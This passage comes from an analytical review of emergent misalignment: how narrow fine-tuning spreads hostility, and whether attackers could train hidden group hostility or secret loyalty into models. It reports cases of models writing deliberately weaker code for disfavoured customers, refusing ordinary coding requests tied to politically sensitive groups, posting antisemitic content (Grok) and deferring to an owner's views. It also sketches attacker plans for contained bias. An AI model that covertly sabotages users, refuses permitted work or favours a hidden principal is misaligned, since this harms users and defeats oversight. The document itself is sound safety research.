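Other kinds of training data have since produced similar results. OpenAI trained a model to give wrong advice about car maintenance, and it then gave a misaligned answer to a request for ways to make money quickly. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists similar results from bad medical advice, training that rewarded models for cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Since that fondness is harmless, the training examples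 apparently don't have to be harmful.

The effect isn't reliable. Nadaf cites a 2026 paper in which Schreiber and Goldstein report that it largely fails to reproduce across open-weight models. The course-material control also failed in Nadaf's own runs. Models trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for models trained on the course version.

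### Which groups the hostility reaches

Insecure code has no human target, so fine-tuning a model on it may show which groups the model becomes hostile to when nobody has chosen a target. *The Monster Inside ChatGPT* (Berg and Rosenblatt, 2025), a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by two leaders of the company AE Studio, describes such a test on GPT-4o. Their team fine-tuned the model on a few examples of insecure code, then asked it more than 10,000 neutral questions about the futures it preferred for various groups. The original GPT-4o gave only positive answers.

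Berg and Rosenblatt report that, after fine-tuning, answers about Jews were most often extremely hostile, at nearly five times the rate of negative remarks about black people. Questions about Arabs led to hostile content 10% of the time and questions about Muslims 7% of the time. The rate was below 5% for Hispanics, black people, Buddhists and Christians. Answers about white people were the most worrying overall. Some called for the elimination of white people, and others for a world in which only white babies are born.

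The code didn't mention any of these groups, so the differences between them probably come from GPT-4o's pretraining text or its later training. Antisemitic writing is old and common, while writing that attacks Buddhists is much rarer. If that is the explanation, human text does supply a model with some targets, and hostility might be easier to train toward a target that is already widely hated. But training hostility toward a different target might also make the model antisemitic, much as people who reject one out-group tend to reject others.

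The results fit less well with the idea that generalized prejudice is mostly contempt for people with low status, since black people and Hispanics were among the groups that received the least hostility. Developers may have taken particular care over those groups when training GPT-4o, and some of that training may have survived the fine-tuning.

The model wasn't loyal to anyone either. One answer expressed a wish for members of Congress to be puppets under the model's control. Another expressed a hope that more than half of American tech companies would go bankrupt, to China's benefit, even though the model's developer is an American tech company. Partial loyalty also requires a principal that the model favors, so this hostility gives an attacker at most half of it.

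Berg and Rosenblatt's op-ed is weak evidence for any of this. They don't give the rate for Jews, explain how they classified answers, or mention a comparison with a model fine-tuned on secure code. Their questions also invited the model to express attitudes, and a model that writes a hateful fantasy about a group might still give good tax advice to a member of that group.

### A harmful character that was there before training

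Researchers disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. Nadaf contrasts two explanations. The first is that bad examples are evidence about who is writing, so training shifts the model towards a bad author, and it then answers every question as that author would. Marks and colleagues similarly suggest that training selects a persona. The second explanation is that the spread is a by-product of optimisation. Training changes whatever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights also affect other behaviour.

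To test the first explanation, Nadaf looked for a harmful character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model not yet fine-tuned on harmful data. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Only the description changed, so any difference in the model's internal signals came from it. Nadaf averaged these differences and kept the four main directions, out of a possible 5,120, for each of four subjects. A small set of directions like this is called a subspace.

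The subspaces for the four subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.0008 for random subspaces. So the model represented reckless speakers similarly whether they were talking about code or sport.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing the part of its internal signals in the shared subspace. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning, increased misalignment the more strongly it was added, up to 45.4%, while adding a random direction at the same strength had no effect.

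This is good evidence that, at least in this model, narrow training draws on something already there, but weaker evidence about what that thing is. When Nadaf removed the subspace, the model also stopped learning the narrow behaviour, and its score for following the harmful training fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The removal may have taken away the ability to play any bad character. If so, an attacker could not easily separate hostility to the chosen target from harm to everyone else, because both would depend on the same thing.

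When the subspace was removed only after the harmful fine-tuning, about 36% of the misalignment went away, so a trained model has other ways to express it. Three attempts to edit the trait out of the finished model's weights also failed. In one, about 97% of the structure had re-formed inside the part the edit was supposed to clear. If hostility spread too far, both attackers and defenders might be unable to cut it back afterwards.

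The substrate claim also depends on the structure coming from human text. Nadaf worked with an instruction-tuned model, so post-training could have created the harmful character or made it more distinct, perhaps by teaching the model to contrast good assistants with bad ones. Repeating the extraction on a base model would help settle this.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, by Haseeb and Tahir (2026), looks for shared parts instead of shared directions. They fine-tuned three versions of a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. For each version, they copied the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved it towards misalignment. Of the 368 heads, three ranked in the top five for all three versions. If the rankings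 were unrelated, we would expect about 0.001 heads to do so.

They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's output. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
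| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, although the test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Moving their outputs from one version of the model to another recovered 59% to 119% of the original effect on which answers the model preferred. These results don't show whether the heads carry a general harmful character or something narrower, such as a tendency to give reckless advice.

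### Closeness to the training examples

Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning generalises in the ordinary way, most strongly to questions that resemble the training data, and that researchers can predict the spread before training starts. They think talk of evil personas is misleading.

They took 822 questions that people had put to chatbots, all of which a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. As the original model finished reading each question, they recorded its internal signals at a middle layer. They did the same for the prompts in the harmful training data and calculated

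distance = 1 − cos(h, μ)

where h is the list of signals for the question and μ is the average list for the training prompts. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a small distance means that the model represents the question much as it represents the training data.

They then fine-tuned the models and had GPT-5.4 score their answers for "evilness". Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answer was −0.73, so questions closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

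This is a strong pattern, but the correlation of −0.73 slightly overstates it. Li and colleagues grouped the questions by distance into bins of up to 20 and correlated the bin averages, which hides most of the variation between individual questions. They also reported the layer with the best result, although other layers showed the same trend. For three of the four kinds of training data, open-ended questions tended to be closer, so some of the effect could come from the freedom those questions allow. That doesn't seem to explain the result for insecure code.

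Li and colleagues also rewrote the same content as either advice or code, and the code versions were on average 52.5% less effective at producing broad misalignment. A simple persona account does not easily explain this difference, because bad medical advice implies much the same about its author in either format.

They also challenged the idea that all misaligned models share one direction. In a version of Olmo, an open model, the directions produced by training on medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

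These findings conflict with the persona account less than they seem to. Much of the evidence for a shared structure in fine-tuned models comes from medical, financial and sports advice. These kinds of data have the same format, and Li and colleagues agree that the directions for such data are similar. Nadaf found that the subspace for code overlapped with the others, but derived it from prompts describing a reckless speaker, not from a model trained on insecure code. Both papers could be right if a shared character exists and training on code brings it out only weakly.

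Li and colleagues' main argument against personas is that models told to be evil by a prompt don't show the distance pattern. Their average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models, but the results with the prompt varied widely by model. Olmo's correlation was almost the same with the evil prompt (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65), while Google's Gemma went from +0.69 with the prompt to −0.84 after fine-tuning. Since one of the four models behaved as the persona account would suggest, this evidence seems too weak to rule the account out.

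### What each explanation implies for one hated group

None of the models in these three papers was trained to be hostile to a group, so the predictions in this part are inferred from the papers' results. Suppose an attacker trains a model to be contemptuous of Norway and loyal to a particular company.

| Explanation | Other groups | Unrelated behaviour | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared harmful persona | Hostility to Swedes and Buddhists alike | Bad medical advice, praise for dictators | At risk like everyone else |
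| Closeness to the training data | Swedes well before Buddhists | Little change in distant subjects or formats | Mostly safe, except on subjects near Norway |
| Recurring attention heads | No clear order | Likely if the same heads serve other harmful behaviour | Unclear |

If the persona explanation is right, the attacker's plan would mostly fail. The model's contempt for Norway would be one expression of a generally harmful character, and nothing in that character would keep the model from harming the company too.

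The closeness explanation is better for the attacker. If the company asks for help with its payroll, the question has little to do with Norway and the answer should be fine. However, a company that trains a model to be hostile toward Norway presumably cares about the country, so it will often ask about Norwegian customers, competitors or laws. Those questions are closest to the hostile examples, and the model's answers to them could harm the company too. Format would also matter, so a model trained on rude chat replies might be hostile in conversation but normal when it writes software.

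The recurring attention heads are compatible with either explanation. Haseeb and Tahir found them in three versions of a single small model, all trained on bad advice, so we don't know whether hostility toward a group would use them too. If it did, a defender could monitor those heads.

To check the closeness prediction, a researcher could measure the distance between the hostile examples and questions about a few dozen groups before any training, rank the groups by expected hostility, and then compare that ranking with the trained model's answers. I'm not confident that they would match. When Li and colleagues reworded questions without changing their meaning, or added a few random tokens to the end, distance no longer predicted how harmful the answers were. Questions that differ only in the name of a group are also very similar, so distance may be too crude to rank them.

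Containment is also difficult to test. Adding the random tokens changed the average evilness of answers to the same question by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. A friendly answer to one wording of a question about Swedes would therefore be weak evidence that the model is not hostile toward them.

Berg and Rosenblatt's results don't fit either of the simple predictions. A uniformly harmful persona should have been about equally hostile to every group, and it's hard to see why insecure code would be more similar to questions about Jews than to questions about Buddhists. A more specific persona would explain the difference, since people who write extremist propaganda have particular enemies. The persona explanation may therefore need several harmful personas with different targets, which makes it more plausible but harder to use for prediction.

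### Whether a group supplies a motive

Li and colleagues also mention a 2026 paper by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and others, which argues that broad misalignment is easier to train than misalignment limited to one task. If this is also true of group hostility, hostility trained toward one target would spread to others unless the attacker worked to contain it.

But group hostility may be a special case. Human text describes many patriots who despise one enemy and treat everyone else decently, but few people who deliberately give dangerous medical advice and are kind and honest about everything else. This contrast is probably the best argument that group bias helps keep hostility confined to its target.

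Betley and colleagues found much less spread when the training examples gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, namely that it was course material. This gives some support to the idea that hostility toward one target may spread less when the examples give a reason for it. Group membership could supply such a reason, because a war explains contempt for the enemy without implying that the speaker is cruel to everyone.

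The comparison is limited, though, because a soldier who insults the enemy may well want to hurt somebody, while a teacher who writes vulnerable code doesn't. A reason that excuses malice might limit the spread less than a reason that removes the malice. Nadaf's results also suggest that reasons have a fairly small influence. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than the same step on the course version, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that the two had in common. After full training, the difference in actual answers had disappeared.

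Hostility can also seem contained when it isn't. Jan Dubiński and colleagues found in a 2026 paper, cited by Nadaf, that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it until a contextual trigger appears. A model trained with a wartime justification for hostility might pass ordinary tests, then become hostile to many kinds of people whenever a conversation mentions war.

Hostility might be harder to contain when an attacker trains it toward several targets. Nadaf spread a fixed amount of harmful data across four subjects and found that it shifted the model towards misaligned answers more than the separate parts would have. The model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for a single subject, but this difference wasn't statistically reliable. If hostility to groups works in the same way, adding targets would make the model look more like a generally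 hostile character and less like a partisan with one grievance.

### From one ruler to authoritarians in general

Like hostility, loyalty could spread beyond its intended target. Suppose someone wants a chatbot to favour Kim Jong Un's views whenever a conversation touches on the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions, and to behave normally otherwise. Training might instead produce a model that supports authoritarian governments in general, or one that is harmful in many contexts. Users would notice either problem much sooner than a slight bias towards Kim's views.

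It is reasonable to worry that hostility trained toward one target will spread, because training a model on slanted answers about one political topic can shift its answers on others. The main evidence against this is that, in existing demonstrations, small models trained to be loyal reportedly showed no unexpected behaviour outside that loyalty.

That direct evidence should count for more than an analogy with insecure code, but it mainly concerns favouring one party, not hostility towards another. Training examples can show a model favouring someone without being cruel, so they needn't imply that it has a bad character. Hostile examples do imply a bad character, at least towards the target, and they are more similar to the data that produced emergent misalignment.

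The evidence is mixed on whether loyalties would spread further in larger models, as one might expect if those models know more about which views go together. Haseeb and Tahir's 3-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of 168 prompts outside their training subjects, so small models can generalise too broadly. Nadaf's model was more than four times as large, yet training it on insecure code produced a rate of at most 5.2%. The two papers used different questions and training data, so this isn't a fair test of size, but it gives no reason to dismiss the demonstrations just because the models were small.

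The attacker might not mind if the trained bias spread somewhat. A model that favoured every authoritarian government would still favour Pyongyang in a dispute with Washington, but not reliably in one with Beijing.

### The comparison that would test the claim

None of the studies discussed here compares hostile training that names a group with hostile training that doesn't. Hu and colleagues' partisan tweets involved groups but had no matching version without them, and the insecure-code experiments had no groups in the training data. We therefore have no direct test of whether group bias makes hostility easier to instil, or of whether it keeps hostility from spreading.

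A useful experiment would have to separate the effect of targeting a social group from the effect of having any clear boundary. If a model is trained on bad answers about Norwegians and good answers about everyone else, the good answers alone may teach it to give bad answers only about Norwegians. The control should have an equally clear but non-social boundary, such as bad answers about one make of car and good answers about all others. Both versions should use the same number of examples, and their bad answers should be about equally harmful.

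If group bias matters, the version with Norwegians should learn its hostility from fewer examples, and that hostility should spread less to other targets. If the two versions gave the same results, models could still learn narrow hostility, but they would be learning it as they learn any other rule with an exception. If hostility spread further in the version with Norwegians, group bias would be an obstacle to the attacker. Asking each version Berg and Rosenblatt's questions about the futures of named groups, before and after training, would be an easy way to start measuring this.

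## Group-specific behaviour in deployed systems

The experiments described so far can't show whether ordinary users encounter group bias. Researchers have looked for it in logs of real conversations and in the code that finished models write for different customers. This evidence is closer to everyday use than a training experiment, but the causes of any bias are harder to trace.

### Conversations with real users

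Hu and colleagues also searched two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains over half a million conversations with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4), and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million with 25 models. The team scored the tone of every sentence that began with "We are" or "They are", the same way as in the sentence-completion test. Models wrote 20,754 of these sentences and users wrote 4,641.

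In the published version of the study by Hu and colleagues, models' "we" sentences had 80% higher odds of being positive than their "they" sentences, and their "they" sentences had 57% higher odds of being negative. For users, the figures were 86% and 158%. The preprint gives separate odds ratios for each collection.

| Who wrote the sentences | Favouritism ratio | Hostility ratio |
|---|---|---|
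| WildChat models | 1.71 | 1.40 |
| WildChat users | 2.17 | 2.20 |
| LMSYS models | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| LMSYS users | 1.55 | 3.08 |

This supports the presence claim for chatbots in actual use, including some that had looked almost unbiased in the sentence-completion test. But the sentences depend on what users asked for. A baker who wants an "About us" page will get something like "We are a family business", and a tenant who wants a complaint letter will get something like "They are ignoring the mould". In both cases the model writes from the user's point of view because the task requires it, not because the model favours a group.

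A model may also copy its user's tone. Hu and colleagues raise this possibility, and also suggest that the effects of safety training may weaken over a long conversation. Their figures give mixed support for copying. Both users and models were more hostile in LMSYS than in WildChat, as we would expect if models copy users. But LMSYS models showed more favouritism than WildChat models, even though LMSYS users showed less than WildChat users. Both comparisons are weak evidence because the two collections also involve different models. A better test would be to resend the same requests with the hostile wording removed and see whether the replies became warmer towards "them".

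Liu and colleagues ran a similar analysis on the Chinese-language part of WildChat. The models' sentences had ratios of around 2 for both favouritism and hostility, while users' sentences showed no significant favouritism and only a weak tendency to be negative about "them". This is some evidence that the models weren't copying their users' bias, but only 493 of the 4,079 sentences came from users, so the analysis could easily have missed a bias in them.

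Liu and colleagues conclude that real conversations amplify the bias, because the ratios were higher in WildChat than in their sentence-completion test. However, the test used Chinese models and WildChat used ChatGPT, so the difference in models could explain the higher ratios.

### Code for groups that Beijing disfavours

Insecure code can expose people's data, so bias in generated code may do more harm than a cold sentence about "them". In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike reports its tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. CrowdStrike tested the open-weight model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results.

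The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and changed only the description of the customer in its system prompt, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The model did each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, for 30,250 requests in total. Another language model scored the security of each reply from 1 to 5. Judged against a person's scores for 85 of the replies, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

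DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its replies when the prompt had no added description. That is close to the 16% that Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives for a Western open model. DeepSeek-R1's figure rose to 27.2% when the request was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports that the code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

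The rise to 27.2% is a relative increase of about 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Each version of the prompt produced 250 replies. If the baseline also came from 250 replies, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, so we would expect a few such gaps among 121 versions. The pattern across several disfavoured groups is therefore better evidence than the Tibet figure.

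In a follow-up, the team asked the model for a complete website for Uyghurs, with a sign-up form and an admin panel. The website worked but didn't check who was logged in, so anybody could open the admin panel and see users' data. The model's website had severe flaws every time the team repeated the request, whereas its websites for a football fan club had milder ones.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. In some of these cases, DeepSeek-R1 described the group as sensitive in its visible reasoning, planned the code in detail anyway, and then refused.

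### Sabotage or side effect

CrowdStrike suggests that training DeepSeek's model to follow the Communist Party's values, as Chinese law requires, led it to associate these groups with bad things, which then affected its code. It calls this a possible case of emergent misalignment, although the harm is narrower than usual because it depends on the customer named in the prompt. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code.

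The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* mentions two other explanations. The model might be following rules to produce worse code for certain groups, or its training data might contain less code of good quality from places like Tibet. The second explanation doesn't fit Falun Gong well, since the group is headquartered in the United States. Researchers could test it by requesting code for the same control system but saying it is for Greenland, which presumably also supplies little code but isn't a sensitive subject in China.

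In earlier CrowdStrike figures, which the *Washington Post* reported in September 2025, about 23% of DeepSeek's replies to ordinary requests were insecure or faulty, compared with over 42% for projects linked to the Islamic State. DeepSeek also refused 61% of the Islamic State requests. Western models refuse requests linked to terrorism too, so this part of the pattern isn't specific to Beijing's enemies and may have another explanation.

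Some of the insecure code may come from partly suppressed refusals. Developers train models not to help certain groups, and a model that helps one of them anyway may write worse code. DeepSeek's political training could then have added to the groups its model was trained not to help. If so, an attacker could build on ordinary refusal training and wouldn't need the group bias in human text. CrowdStrike could test this by checking whether the prompts that led to the most refusals also led to the most flaws.

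The main finding also needs a proper replication. The forum post *gersonkroiz's shortform* describes an attempt that tested two of the triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five replies per task. It found no noticeable difference, and neither did a simpler version in which the judge only checked the code for a particular weakness. But 100 replies per trigger is too few to reliably detect a rise from 19% to 27%. The post also warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that the people attempting the replication had no background in security.

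If CrowdStrike's results hold up, they are mixed evidence on whether group-specific behaviour stays contained. Customers outside the disfavoured groups apparently got normal code, so the worse treatment stayed fairly close to its targets. But if training the model in what to say about politics caused this treatment, the effect spread from political speech to programming. The tests provide no evidence on whether in-group bias makes partial loyalty easier to train.

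It's also unclear how well such behaviour survives when another developer trains a model on the original model's outputs. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses was often more biased than DeepSeek-R1 itself. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports nearly the opposite for a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. V4 Flash responded that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model that the company CTGT trained on its outputs responded that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in them. CTGT designed its model for financial work, so the training data may have contained little about politics.

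### American government customers

Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm and large US government contractor, later tested whether Chinese models write worse code for the US government. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) describes the firm's more than 2,800 trials, run in May 2026 on four Chinese models and an American one, Claude Opus 4.6. In the prompts, the user appeared to work for various organisations.

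Three of the four Chinese models wrote code with more security flaws when the user seemed to work for the US government. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase, with roughly 130% more vulnerabilities than for a neutral user. The increases were smaller for MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, so not every Chinese model has this problem.

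Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more secure code for the American government user than for the neutral one. The model may have taken into account that government software needs to be more secure, which is a more ordinary explanation than favouritism towards its developer's country. The Chinese models' results are hard to interpret for the same reason, because changing "a user" to "a US government agency" changes the apparent job as well as the nationality. A fairer comparison would use the same kind of agency in several countries. Longer code also tends to contain more flaws, so researchers should compare flaws per line.

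Booz Allen's technical appendix, *What's in America's Code*, reports repeating key tests up to 15 times per scenario and running matching tests with Russian subjects to check whether the effect was specific to China. Booz Allen says that its evidence doesn't show backdoors or deliberately inserted flaws, and calls the results a snapshot from one experiment. It also recommends that the US government block Chinese models by default, a much stronger conclusion than one experiment can support by itself.

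Refusals were easier to interpret. On politically sensitive coding tasks, refusal rates averaged 80% for MiniMax, 54% for Qwen3-Coder, 32% for Kimi and 8% for DeepSeek, compared with 2% for Claude. The strongest refusals concerned Taiwanese independence and the Hong Kong democracy movement. MiniMax also repeatedly refused to check the security of code for a US weapons system. A customer can see a refusal and use another model, so unequal refusals are less useful to an attacker than code that looks correct but isn't.

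Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports a direct comparison in which Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. Its code for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable. That is much less than 130%, though the 19% refers to the likelihood of hackable code and the 130% to the number of flaws.

Some variation between customers is normal even when a model isn't biased against anyone. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) describes giving coding models demographic information about the user, and reports no systematic difference in security between personas. But for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, an automatic checker found between 34 and 71 issues depending on the persona, and 48 with no persona. Someone who compared only the worst persona with no persona could have reported almost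 50% more issues, so a few striking comparisons aren't enough to show bias. The study doesn't refute the results for the Chinese models, because nearly all of the issues were minor and demographic groups aren't political enemies.

Taken at face value, the tests of US customers support the presence claim. The behaviour they report is closer to partial loyalty than anything in the conversation logs, because the models give some groups worse help with the same task. But the tests can't show that the models learned this difference from human text. Censorship training or a developer's deliberate choice might have produced it.

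### Grok's antisemitic posts

Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI changed the public instructions for Grok, its chatbot that answers people on X. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that the new text included the instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* mentions Grok's broad generalisations about people with Jewish surnames.

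xAI blamed a separate change. According to its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7 accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. xAI said that these made Grok susceptible to what X users had posted, including extremist views. The update was live for 16 hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes one of the old instructions, which told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

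On this account, xAI wanted a chatbot willing to offend people but didn't want attacks on Jews. That's plausible, since the company deleted the posts and apologised. But the instruction xAI called a mistake closely resembles the one it had published on purpose a few days earlier. The two changes also came so close together that outsiders can't separate their effects.

xAI also said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This can't be the whole explanation, because the quoted instructions don't mention Jews. The target must have come from the posts Grok was reading, from what the model had learned in training, or from both. To find out, one could give the same instructions and the same posts to several models. If all of them became antisemitic, the posts would probably be enough to explain it. If only Grok did, its training would be the more likely cause.

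The incident supports the shiftability claim, since a change in instructions was apparently enough to make a deployed model openly hostile. It is also some evidence against containment, because the hostility didn't stay limited to one group. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reports that Grok also made offensive comments about Polish politicians and insulted Turkey's President Erdogan, after which Turkey blocked some of its content. However, users may have asked for those insults, and nobody had tried to limit Grok's hostility to one group, so an attacker who did try might have kept it narrower.

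### Looking up the owner's opinion

Grok also looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites a case of this kind, in which a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one person's views.

The searches alone don't show that anyone at xAI wanted them. A model asked for its own opinion might look up its owner's without being trained to. The searches also don't show how much Musk's posts affected the answers. Grok could have read the posts and disagreed, or given the same answer without searching. Researchers could measure the effect by asking the same questions with Musk's posts removed from the search results, then with posts under his name that express the opposite view. If the answers followed the posts, Grok would be deferring to Musk and not just agreeing with him.

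Even then, this would be deference to one man rather than favouritism towards a group, so it bears only indirectly on the four claims. It also doesn't involve hostility. The antisemitic posts were hostile, but they didn't serve Musk or xAI, who had to deal with the consequences. Both incidents involved the same chatbot, but neither is evidence that its hostility and its deference to Musk had a common source.
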